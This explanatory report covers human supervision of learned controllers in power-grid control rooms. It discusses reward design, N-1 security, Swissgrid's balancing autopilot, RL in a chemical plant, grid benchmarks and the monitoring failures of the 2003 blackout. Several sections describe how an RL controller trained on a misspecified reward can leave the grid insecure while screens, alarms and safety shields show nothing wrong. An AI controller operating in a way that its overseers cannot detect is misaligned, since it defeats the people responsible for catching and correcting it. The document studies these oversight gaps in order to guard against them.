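# Human oversight of learned controllers in critical infrastructure control rooms

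## What does a control room do, and what would a learned controller change?

A control room is where a small team monitors and controls a large technical system, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a railway. The operators on shift rarely see the equipment itself. They read measurements on screens and act through remote commands and telephone calls. For decades the software in these rooms has mostly measured, calculated and warned. When it acted on its own, it followed rules that engineers had written. A learned controller is software that chooses control actions using a rule it has learned from data or from practice in a simulator. Whether operators can supervise such software is an open question. The high-voltage power grid is a good place to study it because there are detailed public records of its blackouts and researchers have trained many controllers on simulated grids.

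### What operators watch and decide

Generators have to match demand at every moment, because a grid stores very little electricity. Power also flows along every available path, dividing according to each path's impedance (roughly, its resistance), so nobody can send it down a chosen line. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout, traces the difficulty of running a grid to these two facts.

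Operators watch frequency, voltage and the current on each line. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Voltage has to stay within a set range. Each line has a thermal rating that limits its current, because a line carrying too much heats up, stretches and sags towards the vegetation below. European Union law requires every grid company, which runs the high-voltage network, to monitor all of these in real time, along with reserves, generation and load.

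*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) gives an inside account of the decisions operators make at RTE, the French grid company. Operators can reroute power by switching lines (a topology action), change the planned output of generators (redispatch), use batteries, or limit consumption by a few percent. They have forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours and a simulator for testing ideas, but they mostly search for solutions by hand and from experience. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take a few hours, so operators often have to commit to a measure before they know whether the problem will occur. In one of the RTE examples, an operator at 7:00 sees a forecast of trouble at 8:30, which may be wrong, and has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take the only preventive action available.

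Four pieces of software stand between the operator and the equipment:

- SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements and switch positions from substations and power plants, at intervals from a few seconds to several minutes, and carries commands back.
- The alarm system compares those readings with set limits and expected switch positions, and sounds or flashes when one is off.
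- The state estimator fits the readings to a mathematical model of the network and computes the likely voltages and flows everywhere, including places without a meter.
- Contingency analysis starts from that estimate, removes pieces of equipment in simulation, and finds which losses would overload something else.

Contingency analysis deals with the grid as it would be after a failure, while the other three describe its current state. European grid companies must run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. In 2003, many control areas in North America had no real-time version.

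Contingency analysis is based on N-1 security, the rule that the grid must be able to lose any single line, transformer or generator without pushing the remaining equipment past its limits. After a failure, operators must prepare for the next-worst loss, and the North American policy of 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to do so. European law defines an alert state, in which every flow is within its limit but some listed failure would break a limit even after the available countermeasures. A company need not comply with the N-1 rule during switching, while it prepares a remedy, or (unless the member state decides otherwise) where the consequences would stay local. A line may also exceed its normal rating for a short time after a failure if operators have a remedy ready that works within that time.

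### A town on two lines

Suppose a town uses 160 megawatts (MW) of power, brought in by two parallel lines rated at 100 MW each. A local power plant can also supply the town, at a higher price.

| Local generation | Import | Flow on each line | Flow on the remaining line if one trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 160 MW | 80 MW | 160 MW |
| 60 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW |

With the plant off, nothing is overloaded and the grid is still not N-1 secure. With the plant at 60 MW, the remaining line would run exactly at its rating. Could the operator save the money and start the plant only after a trip? That depends on how long a line can stand 160% of its rating. If the answer is ten minutes and the plant needs an hour to start, the plant has to run beforehand. (Take the lines to be part of a larger network, so that the exemption for local consequences does not apply.)

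Northern Ohio was in much the same position on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. A large generating unit had dropped out at 13:31, and a 345-kilovolt line tripped at 15:05. The key lines still in service were within their normal ratings, but simulations by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force later showed that certain further losses would have pushed others above their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy, which operated that part of the grid, did not run a contingency analysis after either event, so it did not discover that it needed to act.

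### How a controller learns to run the town

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error, here in a simulator. The state $s$ is what the controller observes at a given step: for the town, the demand, whether each line is in service, the flow on each line and the output of the plant. The action $a$ is what it does next, which in this case means running the plant at 60 MW or leaving it off. After each step the simulator returns a number, the reward. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learned rule, and gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

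$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Research systems are built the same way, with more parts. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of test tasks, designed with several grid companies, in which a controller has to keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The first rewards surviving the step, the second rewards spare capacity on the lines (and is negative when lines are overloaded), and the third subtracts the cost of redispatch and energy losses. In the town, running the plant would raise the reward by increasing the spare capacity on each line from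 20 to 50 MW, but lower it by costing money. The net effect depends on the weights. No term includes the flow after a trip, so that flow affects training only if lines do trip in the simulator.

Suppose a simpler reward subtracts 1 point for each step the plant runs. A trip while the plant is off blacks out the town and subtracts $L$ points, and everything is repaired by the next step. If the chance of a trip in any one step is $p$, always running the plant is worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and never running it is worth $-pL/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting scales both values equally, so the controller does better with the plant off whenever $pL < 1$.

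If each line trips once a year, there are two trips in 105,120 five-minute steps, so $p$ is about 0.000019. If the loss from a blackout is 100,000 points, the expected loss is 1.9 points per step, and the plant should run. But if the lines in the simulator trip only a tenth as often as real ones, the expected loss falls to 0.19, and training will settle on a policy that leaves the plant off. If no line ever trips in training, the size of $L$ makes no difference, because the controller never incurs it.

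Realistic outages would not fully fix this. If a blackout carries a penalty of 10,000 points, the expected loss at the true trip rate is also 0.19, and the controller leaves the plant off. That choice correctly minimises average cost, but N-1 security requires protection against the loss of a line even when that loss is rare.

The obvious remedy is to give N-1 security its own term in the reward. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) does this on a nine-node test network. Its N-1 check removes one transmission line at a time and counts the overloads that would follow, and the reward subtracts a penalty for each. For the town with its plant off, the count would be two, because either line would overload if the other went, so the controller would be penalized at every step even if neither line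 tripped. The penalty does not prohibit insecure operation, so the controller would still leave the plant off if the two penalties came to less than the cost of running it.

The field has not settled on rewards of this kind either. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), which trains a controller to choose topology actions, found that a plain reward for survival guided the controller's search better than complex rewards with several objectives. This may well be the better way to train, but the survival reward does not penalize an insecure position until a simulated line trips.

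Limited evidence, all from simulation, suggests that this matters beyond toy examples. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) compared strong entries from two competitions on simulated grids. In one competition an opponent program cut a line for four hours, up to once a day, and in the other it did not. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing the scenarios scores 80, the entry from the competition without cuts scored 58 without them and 19 with them. Three entries from the other competition scored 64 to 74 without cuts and 45 to 61 with them. The researchers then simulated the loss of each exposed line at every step, before the controller could respond. The entry from the competition without cuts was slightly less prepared than the others in almost all scenarios, but it was the only strong entry they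 had from that competition, and they said they could not draw a full conclusion from it.

Omnes and colleagues also found that two of the entries that had faced cuts were little better prepared for a lost line than a simple baseline program, despite their high scores. For a supervisor, this is perhaps more worrying than their other finding. The researchers suspected that these controllers mostly repaired trouble after it arose.

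*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one case in which an attacker cut a critical line on a grid run by a standard controller. The disturbance spread to several more lines within about six time steps, and a blackout followed. After further training against attacks, the same controller kept the grid running. Marchesini and colleagues argue that test environments should go through component failures exhaustively, or use attackers tailored to the controller under test, instead of relying on random outages.

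### Why the screen looks normal

While the badly trained controller runs the town's supply, the operator on shift sees each line carrying 80 MW against a rating of 100. Frequency and voltage are fine, and no alarm sounds. On a mild day, when the town uses 95 MW, leaving the plant off is the right decision, and a well-trained controller would do the same. Months of light load would therefore give the operator no reason to doubt the controller. The problem appears only in the contingency analysis, so the operator will find it only if that analysis is running and somebody looks at the result. A person can do the calculation mentally for two lines, but not for hundreds.

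Automatic checks can have the same blind spot. One helper routine in *RL2Grid* does nothing as long as every line is below 95% of its capacity, so at 80% the learned policy would not act at all. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) adds a safety shield, a separate check that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if a line would exceed 98% of its limit. With both lines in service, leaving the plant off would pass that check too, because a shield only protects against the conditions its designers put into it.

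### In what sense the policy is opaque

The policy in the shielding work is a neural network with two hidden layers. An engineer can print every number in it and repeat every calculation, so calling it a black box is a little misleading. But none of those numbers corresponds to a statement like "keep the import below 100 MW", and a network of that shape with 100 inputs and 256 units in each layer (sizes chosen only for illustration) has more than 90,000 of them before the output layer. To learn what the policy does at 160 MW of demand, the engineer has to run it at 160 MW, and then run it again for 170 MW. The engineer can also read the reward, but it describes what training encouraged, so reading it isn't enough to predict what the finished policy will do in a given state.

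A conventional optimiser is readable in a stronger sense. Molodchyk, Drögehorn and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch*, some of whom work at the German grid company 50Hertz, write redispatch as a cost to minimise subject to explicit limits on every generator and line. Their procedure solves this problem, simulates the loss of each line, adds the limits that the worst loss would break, and solves again until no loss breaks a limit. For the town, the first solution is to leave the plant off. The outage check then finds 160 MW on the remaining line, and the second problem reads

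$$\text{minimise } c\,g \quad \text{subject to} \quad 160 - g \le 100,$$

where $g$ is the plant's output and $c$ its extra cost per megawatt. The answer is $g = 60$. If somebody had forgotten the constraint, a colleague could find the gap by reading the formulation. And if no answer satisfies all the constraints, the solver reports that, whereas a policy network always puts out some action.

Still, no operator can check the optimiser's solution for a national grid by eye, and that solution is only as accurate as the optimiser's model and forecasts. Molodchyk and colleagues point out that current redispatch plans treat forecasts as certain, so operators have to adjust the plans by hand in real time.

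A grid company might want a learned controller partly for its speed, since the heavy computation happens in training and a finished policy responds almost at once. The stronger argument is that no existing method finds the best combination of topology actions at scale. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load allows 55 switching configurations by the count in *RL2Grid*, and a single substation in its larger grids can allow more than 65,000. RL does not yet find the best combination reliably either. With training capped at 48 hours, none of the standard algorithms in *RL2Grid* kept the larger simulated grids in its main results running for more than about 29% of the month on average.

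### Who acts, and what supervision requires

The errors an operator has to catch depend on how work is divided between the operator and the controller. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of grid and railway companies, distinguishes three working modes.

In AI-assisted full human control, the machine gathers information and may propose options, but only the operator acts. GridOptions, a tool already in use in a grid company's control room, works this way and offers several plans with their advantages and drawbacks. A familiar danger is that operators accept bad advice out of habit (automation bias). A less familiar danger is that the tool gives no advice at all. In the town example, a tool that proposes measures only when a line nears its limit would propose nothing at 80%.

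In joint decision-making, the machine and the operator can each observe, decide and act, so each needs a way to track what the other is doing. Otherwise the operator may assume the controller is looking after the plant, while the controller's designers assumed the operator would.

Under full AI-based control, the machine carries out whole functions by itself and the operator directs them at a high level, ideally without intervening. The framework requires that people can still take back detailed control when something goes wrong. To do so in the town, the operator must notice that a plant is off when it should be running, with no command or alarm to draw attention to it.

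A person is present in all three modes, but presence alone is a poor test of supervision. A more useful working definition is that an operator meaningfully supervises a learned controller if the operator can notice a bad action or failure to act, judge that it is bad, and correct it in time, and has the authority to do so.

Each condition can fail on its own. Suppose a storm will reach the town's lines at 8:30 and the plant needs an hour to start. To notice the problem, the operator needs a contingency analysis that does not depend on the controller. To judge it, the operator needs to know whether the controller left the plant off for a reason, such as a forecast drop in demand, or because it never learned to prepare for a trip. The operator must start the plant by 7:30, well before any line is overloaded. If company rules require a manager's consent to spend money on departing from the controller's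 schedule, and the manager doesn't answer the phone until 7:45, the plant will not be ready when the storm arrives.

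## Where do learned controllers already run?

At least one grid company lets partly learned software act without an operator's prior approval, and a reinforcement learning (RL) controller runs part of a chemical plant in Japan. As far as public reports show, RL controllers that switch lines or redispatch generators have worked only in simulators.

### Swissgrid's autopilot

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, uses its Optimizer Autopilot to keep supply and demand in balance. The autopilot does not switch lines or relieve overloads. It responds when production or consumption departs from schedule, for instance because a weather forecast was wrong. If this leaves the country with too little or too much power, Swissgrid activates balancing energy, which means that some power plants produce more or less than planned.

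Swissgrid's balancing roadmap of February 2026 describes two main kinds of balancing energy. Secondary energy is automatic. Plants receive a new signal every second and must be able to respond fully within five minutes. Tertiary energy comes in 15-minute blocks, which operators used to order by hand. Plants get at least two and a half minutes' notice and then ten minutes to ramp up. Tertiary energy is cheaper on average, so operators had to decide how much of it to buy before an imbalance occurred, and secondary energy would cover any shortfall.

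According to Swissgrid, the idea for its advisory tool came from several master's theses, and the first version reached the control room in May 2024. The operators had activated balancing energy for decades and asked "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" They hardly used the tool, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid then brought in a team of interns to help in the control room, and the interns raised the usage rate.

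At a joint meeting, the teams involved agreed simply to give it a try. Giulio Ferraris, a project manager, recalls that the common goal was to make the usage rate as high as possible. Between January and May 2025 they turned the advisory tool into a fully automatic one and put it into operation. (The roadmap dates autopilot mode to April, Swissgrid's other accounts to May.)

The usage rate is an odd target for judging supervision, because it can rise when the advice is good or when declining it becomes harder. The low rate in 2024 is also ambiguous, since some operators may have doubted the tool's advice and others may have had no time to read it. Full automation solved the time problem, but operators could no longer refuse each activation before it happened.

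The software now chooses which balancing energy to use and activates it. Operators keep an overview and regularly check and classify the results. By November 2025 the autopilot was performing 96% of activations, according to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), slides for the firms that trade on its grid. Of the three working modes described earlier, this is closest to full AI-based control, though it covers only one function. Swissgrid's article does not explain how an operator would stop a bad activation.

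### A learned forecast and a written rule

The article describes the tool only as AI, but the slides outline the method. A machine-learning model trained on two years of data forecasts the imbalance, and an optimiser then picks the cheapest mix of balancing products to cover it. The slides do not mention RL or specify the type of model.

So the autopilot is only partly a learned controller. It learned its forecast from data, but it acts on that forecast by solving a cost problem that engineers wrote. A simplified version of such a problem shows how the parts fit together. Let $D$ be the coming shortfall in megawatts and $x$ the tertiary order. Each megawatt of tertiary energy costs $c_T$. If the order is too small, secondary energy covers the rest at $c_S$ per megawatt, and if it is too large, the company pays $c_D$ per megawatt to have plants turn down again. One more megawatt of tertiary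 energy always costs $c_T$. It saves $c_S$ if the shortfall turns out larger than the order, and costs a further $c_D$ if the shortfall turns out smaller. At the cheapest order these effects cancel:

$$P(D > x) = \frac{c_T + c_D}{c_S + c_D}$$

With invented prices of 150, 250 and 50 euros for $c_T$, $c_S$ and $c_D$, the right-hand side is two thirds. If the shortfall is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 300 MW, the cheapest order is about 167 MW, well below the central forecast of 200 MW. If a better forecast narrows the range to 170–230 MW, the cheapest order rises to 190 MW.

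Swissgrid's autopilot cut the average forecast error from 81 to 51 MW compared with the operators. It activated about 26% more of the cheaper products and 28% less secondary energy. Counter-activations, which correct for forecast errors, rose by about 10%. Swissgrid considers this increase worthwhile and describes the autopilot as taking "the riskier, but economically optimal path". The company projected that the autopilot would reduce annual costs from 256 million to 198 million euros. All of these figures are Swissgrid's own.

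This design is easier to supervise than a policy network in one respect, because the forecast is in megawatts and an operator can compare it with the actual imbalance 15 minutes later. The order is harder to judge, because an operator who sees 167 MW ordered against a forecast of 200 MW has to know the prices and the uncertainty to tell whether the difference is sensible caution or a mistake.

Mistakes also do fairly little harm as long as there is secondary energy left to activate, because it corrects them within minutes.

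### When the pricing rule changed

The autopilot had been running for about half a year when Swissgrid's developers warned of "fundamental challenges" to it. Until the end of 2025, a firm that departed from its schedule paid a penalty even if its error helped balance the Swiss grid. From January 2026, a new pricing rule would reward these helpful departures, so firms would start making them on purpose.

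The forecasting model had learned from two years in which firms had little reason to do that. Suppose the country is 100 MW short and the autopilot orders 100 MW. If traders also supply 80 MW to earn the reward, the country ends up with 80 MW too much. The developers said their existing model could not anticipate such reactions, and that a model trained on recent data would do better when traders reacted but worse the rest of the time. They proposed running both and having a third model learn how to combine them. They also planned monitoring, alarms, dashboards, a weekly newsletter and joint training for the people in the control room.

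Large imbalances almost disappeared in the first months under the new rule, according to *Active Balancing Meeting*, a Swissgrid presentation from June (Loser, 2026). Swissgrid counted 179 imbalances of more than 500 MW in the first four months of 2025 and 10 in the same months of 2026. But the imbalance became harder to predict. It switched between shortage and surplus 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7, and its autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles earlier ones) fell from 0.85 to 0.72.

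Swissgrid had prepared for this by having software select the most accurate forecasting model, building models that specialise in particular data, and making the optimiser more risk-averse. Even so, traders' positions caused unpredictable swings of more than 150 MW every week. In one case they made a bad situation worse, and the grid used all of its secondary energy, which was the cheap way to correct the autopilot's errors.

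The cost of balancing energy also fell by up to 75% in early 2026, but the pricing rule changed at the same time, so the drop is weak evidence of the autopilot's effect.

For operators, the episode means that a good record in 2025 was only partial evidence about 2026. The software also keeps changing. Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from April, describes a growing family of connected modules that the company's engineers revise in short cycles. Swissgrid wants someone who loves the speed of "vibe coding" (having AI write most of the code) but understands that in critical infrastructure the final details must be rock solid. The advertisement also describes Swissgrid as the first European grid company to run such a system.

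### Cooling and distillation

Google's data centres made the same change from advice to control several years earlier. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system DeepMind and Google built in 2016 that recommended cooling settings, which staff then applied themselves. By August 2018, a new version was controlling the cooling directly.

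Google's AI system for data centre cooling took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met a set of safety constraints. Cooling Post reported that the data centre's local control system then checked the actions before carrying them out. The announcement, quoted in ITOps Times, mentioned eight safety mechanisms and continued supervision by the data centre's operators. A person could take over if an action seemed too risky, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*.

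The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*. All of this describes the system as it was in 2018. In the published description, the networks learned to predict, and a separate step chose the action within written limits. The method therefore resembles Swissgrid's, although ITPro called it reinforcement learning.

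The chemical plant is a clearer case of RL. ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from ingredients that include butadiene, which a distillation column separates from similar hydrocarbons. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which the industrial automation company Yokogawa sponsored, explains that the column runs continuously and that changes in temperature, the incoming mixture or the heat supply can spoil the product or waste energy. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed an RL algorithm for such processes in 2018.

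Rubber Journal Asia's *Eneos applies Yokogawa's AI control at chemical plant* describes an initial test in which the controller ran the column for 35 days. The controller then stayed on for almost a year. On 30 March 2023, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced its formal adoption, which they believe was the world's first for a reinforcement learning system in direct control of a plant (Yokogawa, 2023). Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller is still in use.

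In the announcement that circulated as Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, the companies reported 40% lower steam use and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. Manual control is a fairly weak comparison, though a relevant one for this plant, which had struggled to automate the process before. The figures also come from the seller and its customer, and the long run on a real column is better evidence than any single percentage.

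Neither success transfers easily to the high-voltage grid. In a column or a cooling system, the controller makes many small adjustments, and a poor one soon shows up in product quality or energy use. On the grid, a missing N-1 precaution has no visible effect until a line trips.

### Scores on simulated grids

Much of the research on RL for grid control uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator developed by RTE. It calculates the power flows after each action and enforces several limits that real operators face. Generators can change their output only at a limited rate, and a line that has just disconnected cannot be reconnected for several steps. The run ends if demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off.

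Grid2Op was the main platform for Learning to Run a Power Network, an annual competition held from 2019 to 2023. No single method dominated. *Learning to Run Power Networks* lists a leading 2020 entry that used evolutionary search, a 2022 winner that planned ahead by tree search, and 2023 winners that used a tuned version of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard RL algorithm). Expert systems without RL also finished in the top three several times. One competition had a track on warning the operator.

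According to the same paper, every entry since 2019 has used a controller that does nothing below a warning level, like the 95% threshold in *RL2Grid*'s helper routine.

The paper, from August 2026, tests a controller modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. When a line's load passes the warning level (98% in the basic version), the controller simulates possible switching actions and their consequences several moves ahead. It makes up to 250 attempts, with more of them on the branches that look promising, and then acts. The test grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and a full run lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

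| Controller | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, another standard RL algorithm | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, redispatch | 20.7% |
| PPO, topology actions | 40.3% |
| PPO, trained first by imitation | 51.2% |
| PPO with adapted reward and hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-inspired, original reward | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-inspired, survival reward | 98.4% |

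The last three figures average the best results of four training runs. One of the standard algorithms did much worse than leaving the grid alone, so a poorly designed RL controller can easily do harm.

A score of 98.4% is impressive on a benchmark, and the researchers consider this grid effectively solved, but it would be a bad record for a real control room. The score is the average share of the month survived, so the missing 1.6% comes from runs that ended early. If those runs failed halfway through on average, about 3 in 100 ended in a collapse. At 28 days per run, that is one collapse roughly every two and a half years. The comparison is loose, since the scenarios may be harder than ordinary months, but it shows that a high survival score can still mean an unacceptable failure rate.

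The best controller also needed about 40 million training steps. If each step represents five minutes of grid operation, that is about 380 years, so the training has to happen in a simulator.

In the same paper, a version of the controller whose search had no learned policy or value estimate to guide it still survived about 90% of the month, after 25 million steps. Much of the controller's performance therefore seems to come from looking ahead in simulation rather than from what it learned. The controller would then be only as good as the simulation it searches, which would sometimes be wrong on a live grid.

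The competitions let each team choose its own inputs and set of actions, usually a small one, which made results hard to compare. Marchesini and colleagues built *RL2Grid* partly to fix this. It has 39 standard tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations, the largest with 186 lines. Of these, 32 involve topology actions and the other seven involve redispatch and curtailment (ordering wind or solar plants to produce less). Some tasks also include planned maintenance, batteries or random line cuts.

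To keep the topology tasks manageable, the researchers sampled possible actions and ranked them by how long the grid survived after each. The easiest level for the 14-substation grid offers the 50 best actions and the next offers 209, so part of the search is done before the controller starts to learn. Grid size alone may not explain the gap between the 98.4% here and the standard algorithms' 29% on the larger grids, mentioned earlier, because the two results come from different algorithms and training budgets.

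### From the simulator to a live network

A real transmission network has thousands of nodes, while the largest *RL2Grid* tasks have 118 substations. The simulator also omits or only roughly estimates some costs. Topology actions are virtually free in *RL2Grid*, but Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers disagree about how often real equipment can switch without wearing out. The team, which includes staff of RTE, 50Hertz and the British grid operator, regards more realistic simulators as necessary before anyone can deploy these methods.

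AI4REALNET, a European research project, is trying to bring such controllers closer to operators in power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about 4 million euros, and its partners include RTE and the Dutch-German grid company TenneT. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, according to its progress report to the European Union (CORDIS, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*). The measures cover people as well as software, with protocols for testing workload and trust. The report describes work in simulators and does not mention controlling a live network.

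The grid software from this project is now an open-source platform, AINETUS. It combines RL agents for topology actions and redispatch with a screen where operators can see warnings and adopt suggestions. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts the platform, lists it at the "sandbox" stage on its *AINETUS* page and describes its output as recommendations to control-room staff. Developers are meant to validate the agents in Grid2Op before any operational use. In a presentation also titled *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Bessa, gave April 2026 as the planned date for joining the components on a virtual machine at RTE. The software would then be on a grid company's computers but still some way from controlling the company's grid.

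A news search up to December 2026 found no report of a grid company letting an RL agent act on a live network. That is weak evidence, because a company could run a trial without announcing it. Still, EnliteAI, an Austrian contributor to AINETUS and one of the firms closest to the work, describes a more modest role for its AI. In an interview published in August (Pucker, 2026, *Stromnetze und Hitze*), its representative Clemens Wasner was asked where the company's AI makes better decisions than a grid company. He replied that it prepares decisions better and does not make them. According to Wasner, a medium-sized grid with a little over a hundred substations has about $10^{11}$ possible configurations at each time step.

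TenneT's GridOptions likewise leaves the action to the operator. Larson (2026) reported in July, in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. In October, PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its work, according to Khan (2026) in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*.

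## What do operators miss when their tools fail without warning?

Learned controllers have been used in too few control rooms, and for too short a time, to have caused a well-documented disaster. The closest evidence comes from accidents in which operators relied on ordinary monitoring software that had stopped working, or that was working but unwatched.

The largest of these, the blackout of 14 August 2003, cut off power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States alone.

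The trouble started in FirstEnergy's area of northern Ohio. According to the task force's simulations, the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures just before 15:05 that afternoon. An hour later it was collapsing, and FirstEnergy's operators had not known that they had lost any lines until about 15:45.

### 12:15: the regional coordinator's model

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored FirstEnergy and 36 other control areas, and was supposed to warn them about problems they had missed.

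At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result that did not fit the readings. While working on the problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst found that one line was out of service but the model still had it carrying power, corrected the entry, and had a good estimate by 13:00. The analyst then went to lunch, having forgotten to switch the trigger back on.

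MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still failed because its model included another line, in southern Ohio, that had hit a tree and tripped at 14:02. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but an operator wrongly replied that it was in service. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line in it for another 20 minutes. MISO then phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, learned that the line was out, and had a working contingency analysis at 15:41.

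The line in southern Ohio had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy. It mattered because one wrong entry disabled the software that could have warned FirstEnergy that its grid was no longer N-1 secure. (The task force also records that MISO's contingency analysis listed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them in FirstEnergy's area. This is hard to square with the rest of the timeline, and a list that long would probably have been difficult to act on anyway.)

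### 14:14: the alarms stop

FirstEnergy's alarm software delivered its last valid alarm at about 14:14. The program stalled while handling one event, and new readings piled up until its buffers overflowed. Most of the control system kept working. Operators could still call up correct readings and send commands, and the same readings still reached MISO and American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring grid company. Operators would have found the later line trips if they had paged through the displays by hand, but nobody knew this was necessary.

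At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. A backup server took over automatically, as FirstEnergy had configured it to do. The stalled alarm program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent an automatic page to the computer support staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Diagnostics showed that every process was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The support staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

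The failure had other symptoms. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed or reported it. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the operator may have written that entry later.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote the industry's operating policies, held its own inquiry. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists the lack of any system for detecting an alarm failure as a separate cause. Support staff learned from automatic pages that computers were failing, but not that the alarms had stopped, and the operators took about 90 minutes to suspect a problem with the alarms. NERC notes that scores of routine alarms would have come in during that time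 on a typical day.

So the silence was itself strong evidence. Suppose a working system produces 40 alarms in 90 minutes, at random moments. The chance that it produces none in $t$ minutes is

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{working}) = e^{-40t/90},$$

which is about 1.2% for ten minutes and 0.014% for twenty. An operator who starts out giving one chance in 1,000 that the alarm system has failed should, by Bayes' rule, put it at about 8% after ten silent minutes and 88% after twenty. Real alarms come in clusters, so the true figures would be lower, but 90 minutes should have been plenty. Nobody was counting, though, and a quiet alarm system is also what operators hope for.

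FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarms had failed before, and one former real-time operator said this failure was no surprise.

### 15:05: three lines and many phone calls

At 15:05 FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Operators could see the line's new status on FirstEnergy's displays if they checked. MISO also received the signal, but as a change in circuit breakers, and its operators had to look up which line the breakers belonged to. They identified the line that evening, when they went through the log.

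MISO also had a tool for monitoring key lines, but it took its outage data from a database that companies did not have to update in real time. NERC concluded that with correct data, the tool would have identified a dangerous position as early as 15:10.

FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis program. The automatic mode had given trouble since the company installed it in 1995, so operators and engineers ran the program by hand when they had questions about the state of the grid. Used this way, it could do little to alert them to problems they did not already suspect. The task force gathered from interviews that the model was probably running that afternoon, but that nobody consulted it.

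The Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree at 15:32. Its load moved to the remaining lines, and the Star–South Canton line jumped from about 82% of its normal rating to 120%. AEP noticed the overload and, at 15:35, asked PJM to start cutting scheduled power trades to relieve it. Neither company knew that Hanna–Juniper had tripped. AEP wanted 350 MW of relief instead of the usual 25 to 50 MW, so the operators tried to confirm why it needed so much before going ahead. The cuts would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Star–South Canton hit a tree for the third time that afternoon at 15:41 and stayed out of service.

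Throughout this period, people outside the control room kept phoning in with better information than the operators had.

| Time | Caller | Message | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star–South Canton tripped and reclosed at 14:27 | No sign of it at their end |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment on site confirms the trip | No alarm, so no problem |
| About 15:35 | A power plant, the Perry nuclear plant and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders | Perhaps "somebody else's problem" |
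| 15:36 | MISO | Another line will overload if Hanna–Juniper trips (it already had) | FirstEnergy says it then found the 15:05 trip, but investigators found no record of this |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree has caused a fault, on a line the crew misnamed | Power was still flowing on the line the crew named |
| 15:45 | AEP | Star–South Canton is out and more lines are overloaded | Recognised that the line was out |
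| 15:56 | PJM | The Sammis–Star line is above its emergency limit | Could not confirm it, and suspected that AEP had lost equipment |

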